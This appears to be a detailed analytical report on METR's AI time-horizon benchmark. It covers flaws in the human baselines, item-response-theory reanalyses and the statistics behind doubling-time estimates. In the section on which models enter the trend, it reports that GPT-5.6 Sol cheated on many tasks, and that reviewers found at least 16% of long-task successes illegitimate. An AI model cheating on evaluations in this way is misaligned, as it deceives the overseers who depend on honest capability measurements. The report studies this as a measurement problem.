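Witkin's main article, *Against the METR graph* in Transformer, called METR's human baselines "awful" and concluded that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. METR had recruited the 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 2025 paper used about three successful baselines per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work earned more. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Many baseliners also worked outside their speciality. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

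METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its earlier publications answer some of the criticism. The incentive to give up early would have removed slow people from the averages and so lowered them, working against any padding of hours by those who stayed. METR accepted in its January note that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners. It also wrote in the 2025 paper that the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so a sample of ordinary programmers could have produced longer times.

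Witkin correctly pointed out that METR's published intervals ignore uncertainty in the baselines, and argued that nobody could calculate proper intervals for such a small, biased sample. The error for a single task is large, but independent errors largely cancel across many tasks, so including baseline uncertainty widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%. This kind of calculation can't detect a bias common to everyone METR hired, but a replication with people recruited and paid differently could. One of Witkin's readers suggested predicting how such a sample's times would differ and then testing the prediction.

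The most striking evidence in the article comes from METR's own code. METR took real problems from one of its software repositories and compared its baseliners with the staff who maintained the code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster:

| Problem | Maintainer | Baseliner | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
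| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

Witkin took this as near-certain evidence that METR inflates the capabilities of AI. That is a fair reading if the question is whether an AI could replace an experienced employee. But the AI models' results matched the baseliners' times better than the maintainers' times. One problem required simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, and the models failed all of their attempts, about 30 in total. A skilled newcomer's time therefore seems to be a better predictor of what AI can do than a maintainer's time.

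Witkin also argued that specialists would save proportionally more time on long tasks, so better baselines would shrink the ratio between long and short task times and show slower progress. The comparison with the maintainers suggests the opposite, because the baseliners needed an extra 64 to 93 minutes on each problem, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code. It inflates short task times by the largest proportion, so removing it would increase the ratio and make progress look faster, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Four problems are too few to be conclusive. METR also designs its ordinary tasks to need much less background knowledge, so the effect on the published trend is probably smaller.

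ErnestScribbler identified another possible bias but could not test it, and has asked METR for the necessary data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical baseliner's. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. The two task lengths are about ten doublings apart as measured, but would be about eleven apart if equally skilled baseliners had done both. The true doubling time would then be about 9% shorter than the measured one.

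## When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

Even exact human times would not tell METR how hard each task is for an AI. Two tasks may each take a person an hour, one because it involves a lot of routine typing and the other because it contains a subtle bug, and an AI may finish the typing but miss the bug. METR's success curve can't reflect this difference because human time is the only information about a task in its formula. School examiners have long estimated difficulty separately, and several researchers have now applied their method to METR's data.

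### Ability and difficulty in school tests

If two students each answer 60% of the questions on different exam papers, the better student is probably the one whose paper was harder. Item response theory deals with this by giving each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a student's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The number a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

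A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the answers alone, by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. A question that only the best students solve gets a high difficulty, and a student who solves hard questions gets a high ability. The simplest version, the Rasch model of educational testing, uses the same discrimination for all questions, so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

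Ability and difficulty scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, and a parent would not know what "two units more able" means.

METR's formula has the same form, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that human psychometrics inspired it. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of ability. For difficulty, METR uses the logarithm of human time instead of inferring a value from the AIs' results. This gives the scale a familiar unit but assumes that all one-hour tasks are equally hard. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for an AI, but left separate difficulties for later work.

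### How closely difficulty follows human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty without using human times. It combined AI results on the 170 TH1 tasks with results on four other benchmarks and fitted the exam formula to all of them, counting a METR task as solved if an AI succeeded in at least half of its attempts. It then compared the estimated difficulties of the METR tasks with the human times. The relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, with each extra unit of difficulty corresponding to 2.26 times as much human time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation.

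That relationship is strong, but it still allows large errors on individual tasks because the suite's tasks take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. If task lengths were spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, someone using the line to estimate a task's human time from its difficulty would typically be off by a factor of about four.

Liu and colleagues also took the best AI in each two-month period and used the line to convert its ability into a horizon. The doubling time was about six months, close to the seven months in METR's 2025 paper. They present this as independent validation, but it is only partly independent, because the line depends on METR's tasks and human times.

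The method has trouble with tasks that no AI can solve, because the results show that these tasks are too hard for the best AI but not by how much. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of Cybench, a set of security contests, because estimates of their difficulty would have been unreliable. But evaluators most need unsolved tasks to measure the next generation of models.

### Typical tasks and the average over tasks

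In a February post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) applied item response theory to the TH1.1 results. The post was later updated to include OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In Moss's method, a task's difficulty depends on its human time plus a random amount specific to that task. Unlike METR, Moss estimated task difficulties, model abilities and the trend together. The fit is Bayesian, so it starts from rough assumptions about each quantity (the priors) and revises them using the data.

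The random amount turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20, so a ten-minute task can be as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

With so much variation, an 80% horizon could mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon, which this report calls the average horizon, is the length at which the AI's success rate is 80% over all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

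To see why they differ, suppose that an AI has a typical 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. A third of the tasks at every length are as hard as typical tasks one fifth as long, a third are typical, and a third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long. The AI's chances on 15-minute tasks are then:

| 15-minute task | As hard as a typical task of | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 minutes | 95% |
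| Typical | 15 minutes | 80% |
| Hard | 75 minutes | 44% |
| Average of the three | | 73% |

The AI's success rate is 15 percentage points higher on the easy task than on the typical one, and 36 points lower on the hard task. The drop is larger because an AI that succeeds 80% of the time has more room to do worse than to do better. Its average success rate across tasks of equal length reaches 80% only when the tasks are about 9 minutes long. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes if defined by success on the typical task, but about 9 minutes if defined by average success. The 50% horizon is one hour by either definition, because at 50% the gains on easy tasks and the losses on hard ones cancel out.

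Moss points out that the average horizon matters to anyone who gives an AI whatever task comes up next, since they don't know beforehand whether it is one of the hard ones.

### Are 80% horizons ten times too long?

The gap in Moss's results was far wider than in this example. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the post. The others come from a comment by Kwa on the newest model in Moss's data at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5:

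| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's | About 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss's, typical task | 21 minutes | About 110 minutes |
| Moss's, average over tasks | 0.8 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what AI can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Variation in difficulty alone can't produce gaps this wide. If difficulties follow a bell curve with Moss's spread and all tasks have the same discrimination, the average 80% horizon can be at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one. The gap is that large only if discrimination is so sharp that an AI either always or never solves a given task. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in discrimination, which Moss also estimated for each task. Even a very strong AI will often fail a task that poorly separates strong AIs from weak ones, which shortens the average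 horizon further.

Kwa objected that METR had never calculated typical horizons. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry agreed that METR's figure is closer to an average horizon. Moss conceded that calling the figure typical was wrong, but doubted that it was an average horizon either, because METR never explicitly averages over a range of difficulties.

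Barry had meanwhile built another Bayesian fit, also using the average definition, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. The most likely reason Barry and Moss disagree is how each treated tasks that nobody had timed. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so when METR's guess at how long a task takes a human was badly off, the error counted as a difference in difficulty. Barry handled timed and untimed tasks separately and defined the horizon only for timed ones. Moss found this explanation plausible and added that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the priors.

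The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim of a tenfold overstatement. Errors in the human times make METR's 80% horizons too short, and Kwa expected a method that accounted for these errors to give a longer average horizon and an even longer typical horizon. Barry's fit matched Kwa's expectation, but Moss's average horizons were well below METR's. The distinction between typical and average horizons still matters to anyone who uses an 80% horizon to predict success on the next task.

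An error in the estimated level of the horizon would also have a limited effect on a forecast. If growth is exponential, Moss's typical 80% horizon reaches one working month in February 2029 and the average one in October 2030. The delay would be the same 20 months for any other target horizon.

### Moss's doubling time

Moss put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's estimate of about four months for the same period. Moss's estimate assumes exponential growth, although other growth curves fit the data about equally well.

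Moss warned that all the intervals in the post are too narrow because the method treats human times as exact. The public data contain only one averaged time for each task, not the individual baselines, and Moss thought that including the uncertainty in human times could change the results a lot. Including it would probably also narrow the gap between typical and average horizons, since some of the apparent variation in difficulty would be explained by error in those times.

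The omission now looks less serious for the doubling time than Moss feared. Even the largest change ErnestScribbler found after allowing for uncertain human times would move Moss's estimate by only about 0.4 months, less than the distance to either end of the interval.

### One curve from human time to difficulty

Moss assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, as did Liu and colleagues. In their October 2026 reanalysis of 26 AIs and 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline that can level off or steepen but can't fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average.

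This spline describes the tasks and is the same for all AIs, whereas Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI. Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that a spline would be better than a logistic curve, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A more complicated curve would also be slower to fit, and reproducing METR's results already took about 300,000 fits. Sharing the spline gets around the shortage of tasks because all 26 AIs help determine its shape, and each AI needs only one parameter of its own, its ability.

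Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions. The simpler one treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The fuller one gives each task a latent difficulty, which is the sum of the spline's height at the task's length, an amount shared by the whole task family, and an amount specific to the task. The family amount accounts for related tasks being hard or easy together, so the fuller version doesn't need METR's square-root weighting. It also accounts for repeated attempts at a task mostly ending the same way, so it gives less weight to an AI's tenth attempt than to its first.

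To find a horizon, the fuller version averages an AI's chance of success over all the difficulties that a new task from a new family might have:

p(t) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βθ))), where θ varies around f(log₂ t)

α is the AI's ability, β is a slope common to all AIs, θ is now the task's difficulty rather than a student's ability, and f is the spline. The 50% horizon is the length t at which p(t) is one half. This is an average horizon in Moss's sense, except that here the spread of difficulties can vary with task length.

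### Testing on unseen families

A more flexible method will always fit the data it was tuned on at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their two versions on task families left out of the fit. They judged the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, so overconfidence and excessive caution both worsen the expected score.

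Two of the scores, the logarithmic score and the squared error, measure the accuracy of the entire success curve. The other two measure the accuracy of only the 50% and 80% horizons. For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. At a length where the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.16 points whichever side of the horizon the task falls on. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the horizon is set at that length.

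Nguyen and Fithian calculated each score with tasks weighted equally, with families weighted equally, and with METR's compromise between the two. In all twelve comparisons, both of their versions did better than a straight line with a shared slope, which was a stronger competitor than METR's separate slopes.

The new method's advantage over the straight line comes mostly from AIs in the middle of the range. For most individual AIs, there is too little data to show that the new method predicts better, and the evidence is convincing only when all 26 are pooled.

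### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the time a task takes a person helps little in predicting whether an AI will solve it.

This makes horizons in that range hard to estimate precisely. An AI that solves half of the two-minute tasks also solves nearly half of the 30-minute ones, so almost any length in between would serve as its 50% horizon. Switching from the straight line to the spline substantially changed the horizons of six AIs that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed task suites.

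For the strongest AIs, the spline and the straight line give almost the same success curves. The latest horizons therefore don't need correcting for the flat stretch, which mostly affects how one interprets the trend's history.

If difficulty rises unevenly with task length, equal multiples of the horizon no longer mean equal gains in ability, and this affects the historical trend. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time the time a task takes humans doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one unit in total. An AI with a two-minute horizon that gains one unit of ability reaches 30 minutes, almost four doublings. An AI with a one-hour horizon that gains the same amount reaches two hours. On METR's chart, the first improvement would look nearly four times as large as the second.

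Nguyen and Fithian found a real example when they plotted each AI's predicted success rate on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At all seven lengths, the predicted success rates of two AIs with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes were much closer together than those of AIs on either side of other large jumps in the horizon. The time AI took to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a poor guide to how long a later tenfold increase should take.

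### Ability scores and METR's chart

If the horizon is an uneven measure of ability, an alternative is to plot the ability scores themselves. Nguyen and Fithian did this for the frontier models, stretching and shifting the scores to match METR's logarithmic axis as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The rescaled scores were visibly closer to METR's published horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates were.

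The match arises because the logarithm of the horizon in a straight-line fit is just the ability score on another scale, and both methods arrive at nearly the same abilities. With a spline, converting ability into a horizon takes an extra step, which magnifies differences in the flat stretch. That stretch has little effect on the ability scores themselves, because they depend on an AI's results on all the tasks and the stretch covers only some of them. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have unintentionally been measuring ability, and that if the relationship does bend, the published numbers should not strictly be called time horizons.

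This supports using the chart to judge how steadily AI is improving, because the trend is still smooth and METR's logarithmic axis is a reasonable scale for ability on these tasks. It is less useful for judging what an AI can do, because an ability score can be related to a day's or a month's work only by converting it to human time. The scores also depend on the task suite. A one-unit gain multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor on tasks like METR's, but may not necessarily make an AI proportionately more useful elsewhere.

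### What happens beyond 30 hours

Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it does, and sketch a hypothetical difficulty curve that bends again after one day. If the curve levelled off there, modest gains in ability would lengthen horizons greatly, as they did between 2 and 30 minutes. If it became steeper, horizons would grow slowly even if ability kept improving at the same rate.

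Going from the 27 hours measured in November 2026 to one working month takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. If each doubling of task length beyond 27 hours added half as much difficulty as before, the increase would take under five months at the same rate of growth in ability. If each doubling added twice as much difficulty, it would take about 19 months.

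*BRIDGE* proposes to save the cost of human baselines by calculating human times for new tasks from AI results, using the straight line fitted to METR's existing tasks. Times calculated this way would follow the line by construction, so they would not reveal a bend in it. Only timing people on very long tasks can show whether the line continues. A plot of difficulty against those times would expose a flat or steep stretch that routine checks of a straight-line fit would miss.

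Such a plot can't show whether the tasks resemble real work or whether human times mean the same thing from one task to the next. Nguyen and Fithian assume both, and also that one ability score per AI and one difficulty score per task are enough to describe the results. Outside software, human time may be the wrong measure of task difficulty. They cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and they suggest that robotics may need a different measure.

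## Estimating a doubling time from a handful of models

A forecaster needs a growth rate as well as a horizon, and METR estimates the rate by fitting a straight line through the horizons of a dozen or so models. Those horizons contain all the errors described so far. Some of these errors cancel when models are compared, but others change the line's slope and therefore the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's success curves don't use release dates, so the steady growth is at least something METR observed rather than an assumption built into the method.

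### The regression and its error

METR regresses the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on its release date by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. If x is the date in months and y is log2(horizon), the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The slope is in doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 0.25 means a doubling every four months. Moss, who estimated horizons and trend jointly, still thought that METR's two-stage procedure "gets the main story right".

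Models don't lie exactly on the line. If σ is their scatter around it, in doublings, and their departures from it are independent, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

For n evenly spaced models over T months, the sum under the root is T²n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)). Doubling the period halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same period reduces it by only about a quarter.

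Suppose the true doubling time is four months and the scatter is 0.4 doublings, so that a model is typically about 30% above or below the line:

| | Ten models over 24 months | Six models over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 2.31 | 2.78 |
| Slope, doublings per month | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 4.7 months | 2.8 to 7.2 months |

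The multipliers exceed the usual 1.96 because an analyst must estimate the scatter from the same few points as the slope. The intervals for the slope are symmetrical, but those for the doubling time extend further above the estimate than below it, because the doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope. With four models over six months, the interval for the slope would include zero, so the interval for the doubling time would have no upper limit.

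A scatter of 0.4 doublings is realistic. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated horizons for ten models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The published doubling time is 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. A regression on the ten published horizons gives nearly the same doubling time and a scatter of 0.36 doublings. With that scatter, the formula gives an interval of 4.3 to 5.6 months.

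GPT-4 affects this estimate far more than any other model because it came out nine months before the next one. The interval for its time horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes. With the other nine models unchanged, the estimated doubling time is 3.9 months if GPT-4's horizon is 4 minutes and 5.5 months if it is 51 minutes.

### Which models enter the trend

METR fits its trend line only to models that set a record when they came out. Of the 33 models with TH1 horizons, 17 were at the frontier on release, as were 11 of the 14 that METR re-estimated for TH1.1. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, the models that set records from November 2025 to April 2026 were Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours), GPT-5.2 (5.9), Claude Opus 4.6 (12.0) and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (17.4). Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.4 hours) and GPT-5.4 (5.7) came out after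 Opus 4.6, so they don't affect the line.

Records are based on measured horizons, which can differ from the true ones. On TH1, xAI's Grok 4 beat o3 with a horizon of 109 minutes to o3's 94, but their intervals were 48 to 235 minutes and 48 to 165 minutes. A model is more likely to set a record if its horizon is overestimated, and the overestimate then makes it harder for later models to set one. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours, which its interval allows, measuring it accurately would have added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the trend line as the next record.

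This kind of luck raises the whole line. The slope would stay the same if every part rose equally, but METR's intervals have widened as its task suite saturates, so luck can now raise a record further than it could in 2024. That would make the measured doubling time somewhat too short. Selecting records also hides some of the scatter, because each point has to be higher than the previous one.

METR's data covers only the models it has tested, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its capacity is limited, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. By autumn 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without horizon estimates. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the frontier appears to reach that horizon only when a later model does. If horizons double every four months,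 each month of delay puts the later point another quarter of a doubling below the true frontier.

Saturation removes the strongest models from the data used to estimate a doubling time. Only 5 of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and after adding Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR added no other model to its TH1.1 chart until at least early October. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated on so many tasks that METR would not endorse any estimate of its horizon. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

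The trend is also fitted to the release dates of public models. In May 2026, METR judged that AI companies' internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more, when the longest horizon among public models was about 12 hours. A constant delay between building and releasing models shifts the trend line later without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. If the delay shortens or lengthens, the doubling time for public models will differ from that for internal models.

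### What one more model does

The effect of one model on the slope depends on how far its date is from the average date. If its horizon is wrong by e doublings, the slope changes by

e(x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

A model's horizon affects the slope most if the model is the first or last in the period, and not at all if it is in the middle. Overestimating or underestimating the last horizon by one doubling changes the doubling time from 4 months to 3.7 or 4.4 in the ten-model example, and to 3.2 or about 5.3 in the six-model example. The estimates of 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 4.6 doublings. If it were the last of six models, choosing one estimate over the other would change the slope by 0.27 doublings per month, more than the entire slope of 0.25.

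METR's results for 2025 show the same sensitivity. On TH1, seven models that year had a longer horizon than any before them:

| Model | Announced | TH1 horizon | Doubling time of 2025 records so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 minutes | |
| o3 | April | 94 minutes | |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 114 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 minutes | 161 days |
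| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 minutes | 179 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 minutes | 147 days |

The last column comes from applying the regression above to METR's horizons. Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and adding it shortened the year's estimated doubling time by 32 days. Even with all seven models, the 95% interval runs from about 100 to 255 days.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) compared growth across years, putting the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The five record-setting models up to GPT-5 give an interval of about 90 to 600 days, which is too wide to distinguish 135 days from 185 or 210.

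### Models from the same company

The error formula treats each model as independent evidence, but the seven record-setters of 2025 came from only three companies, six of them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Successive releases from one company are likely to share training data, methods and perhaps an underlying model. If a company's model is above the trend line because the company found a way to train for long software tasks, its next model will probably be above the line too.

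Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after 2.5 months. Its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer, but a four-month doubling time would have predicted about 0.6. If Anthropic was further ahead of the trend by then, a third Claude model equally far ahead would be weak evidence of faster growth across the industry.

Suppose the ten models in the earlier example are five pairs of neighbouring releases, and both models in a pair depart from the line by the same amount. The standard error grows by 39%, and the analyst has only five independent departures for estimating the scatter. The interval then widens from 3.5–4.7 months to about 3.1–5.7 months. Real pairs won't match exactly, so the true interval would be somewhere in between.

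Analysts could test how much the doubling time depends on any one company's models by leaving out one company at a time and recalculating. Leaving out one model at a time is a weaker test, because a closely related model usually stays in the data.

### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

All models take the same tasks, so many errors affect them all. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, such as a uniform error in the human times, does not change the slope, because the deviations x − x̄ sum to zero.

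WeirdML gives an idea of how well this works across different sets of tasks. Its horizon for Opus 4.6 is three times as long as METR's, and its horizon for GPT-4 is about seven times as long. Because the ratios differ, WeirdML shows about one fewer doubling between the two models than METR does, but its doubling time of 4.8 months is still close to METR's 4.2 to 4.3 months for roughly the same years.

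An error that affects only recent models changes the estimated doubling time. Barry's alternative success curves, for instance, shorten recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and generally change earlier ones less. A 35% cut is 0.62 of a doubling. If horizons seem to have doubled six times in 24 months, but the current ones are 35% shorter than estimated, they have doubled only 5.4 times, and the doubling time is about 4.5 months instead of 4.

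That calculation uses only the two ends of the period. In the ten-model regression, shortening each of the newest three horizons by 35% also raises the doubling time to about 4.5 months. Shortening only the newest one by 35% raises it to 4.2 months.

Undetected cheating has a similar effect, since only fairly strong models can benefit from cheating on long tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Metavert summarises, found on review that at least 16% of the apparent successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Any illegitimate successes that METR's reviewers miss lengthen the newest models' estimated horizons and shorten the estimated doubling time.

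The change from TH1 to TH1.1 made the trend line steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, there are 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1, so the doubling time falls from 172 days to 151 without any new AI model. The doubling time from METR's regression on all its frontier models since 2023 fell by more, from 165 days to 131, partly because the regression included fewer models on TH1.1.

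### Redrawing the tasks for one model or for all

METR calculates its intervals for the doubling time using the same kind of redraws as its intervals for single horizons. If the doubling-time intervals also use separate redraws for each model, one model may get an easy suite while the next gets a hard one, which can't happen when METR actually tests the models.

The alternative is to redraw the tasks once for all the models, recompute every model's horizon on that simulated suite, fit the trend line, and repeat. Suppose ten models were released over 24 months, and the interval for each model's horizon runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. Redrawing the tasks separately for each model treats their errors as independent, which gives an interval of about 3.4 to 4.8 months for a four-month doubling time. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all the models, a shared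 redraw cancels that part, and the interval narrows to 3.7–4.4 months.

Sharing the redraws can widen the interval as well as narrow it. Some simulated suites will have unusually easy long tasks, which lengthen the horizons of the newest models and barely affect the others. Suppose only the newest three of the ten models respond. Shared redraws make their errors move together, and the error in the slope is then 1.7 times as large as with separate redraws, which let the errors partly cancel. Separate redraws therefore exaggerate the uncertainty from the suite's general difficulty but understate the uncertainty from its few long tasks. For a nearly saturated suite, the understatement could matter more than the exaggeration.

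Redrawing tasks keeps the list of models fixed, so it can't show how the trend would look if a company had delayed a release or METR had tested a different model. The regression's standard error reflects the scatter between models, but it misses errors that neighbouring models share. An analyst who wants to measure both kinds of uncertainty has to redraw the tasks, using the same draw for every model, and also redraw the models, preferably by company.

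### METR's doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in period and suite:

| Reported | Period | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | About 7 months | – |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 196 days (6.4 months) | – |
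| January 2026 | Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days (3.6 months) | – |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| October 2026, quoted by Metavert | Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 129 days (4.2 months) | 104–158 days |
| November 2026 | Current rate | Update that introduced TH2 | 3.6 months | – |

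The two long trends both give a doubling time of 196 days, but this agreement is limited evidence that the estimate is reliable, partly because both lines use the same TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trends also cover between twelve and thirteen doublings over nearly seven years, so changing the last horizon by half a doubling alters the average doubling time by only about 4%. The agreement supports the long-run average, but the recent figures, which forecasters use most, depend much more on the task suite. METR also found that the combined TH1.1 line fits its points slightly less well.

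In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested the early trend by leaving out the very short SWAA tasks. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 on the remaining tasks was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025, so the shortest tasks probably did not produce the trend. However, all the models compared had horizons well within the suite's range.

TH1.1's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's interval of 129–211 days. This is weak reassurance because the two suites share most of their tasks. The post-2023 estimate stayed almost the same through 2026, at 129 days, even though METR corrected its regularization mistake and added several models. The correction shortened the recent horizons, which by itself would lengthen the doubling time, so strong new models probably offset this effect.

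### How firm is 3.6 months?

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026. This is within the October interval of 104–158 days, near the fast end, and just below WeirdML's interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. These comparisons aren't strict tests, because the estimates cover different periods and use many of the same models.

Doubling times of 3.6 and 4.2 months correspond to slopes that differ by only 0.04 doublings per month. With a scatter of 0.4 doublings, ten models over two years give a 95% interval of ±0.038 on the slope, which is barely narrow enough to tell the two apart. Six models over one year give ±0.11, which is too wide. Establishing that the recent rate is faster than the earlier one is harder still, because both rates are uncertain.

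The change of task suite also makes the doubling time harder to estimate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026, and the November figure on TH2 was 27 hours, which would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, the November figure would have been about 68 hours. Both figures could fit that faster trend if the same model's horizon is about 60% shorter on TH2 than on TH1.1, which is plausible because the new tasks are harder. But in METR's January comparison of TH1 and TH1.1, only one version of GPT-4 shifted by a similar amount, with a fall of 57%. A reliable trend across the two suites requires testing some of the older models on the new tasks as well.

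Errors in recent horizons also distort the doubling time more when it is estimated over a short period. If the latest horizons should be 35% shorter, an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.0 months when estimated over two years and 4.4 months when estimated over one. The harder TH2 tasks should reduce this error, because much of it arose when models approached the limit of what TH1.1 could measure.

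A forecaster who uses only 3.6 months as the doubling time therefore ignores most of the uncertainty in the trend. Three to five months is a more defensible range for the current doubling time. It covers nearly all of the October interval and allows for the possibility that recent horizons may have been moderately overestimated, though a trend fitted to only a year of models could justify a much wider range.

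## Steady growth, a speed-up or ever-faster growth

Forecasters can extend the trend using a single doubling time only if growth is exponential. If the pace changed in 2024, they have to decide which period's growth rate to use. If the pace is still changing, they can't rely on any past rate.

### Four candidate shapes

In the formulas below, h is the frontier horizon and t is the date in months.

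| Shape | Formula | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential | log₂ h = a + t/D | Every doubling takes D months |
| Two exponentials | log₂ h = a + t/D₁ until date c, then a + c/D₁ + (t − c)/D₂ | The doubling time changes once, from D₁ to D₂ |
| Superexponential | log₂ h = a + bt + qt², with q above zero | Each doubling takes less time than the last |
| Levelling off | h = K / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/s)) | Growth starts out exponential, then slows towards a ceiling K |

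The quadratic in the third row is one kind of superexponential growth. In another, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction r. If the doubling that starts now takes D months, one that starts t months from now takes D − rt months, and the horizon becomes infinite after D/r months. For example, if doublings now take 3.6 months and each is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in three years.

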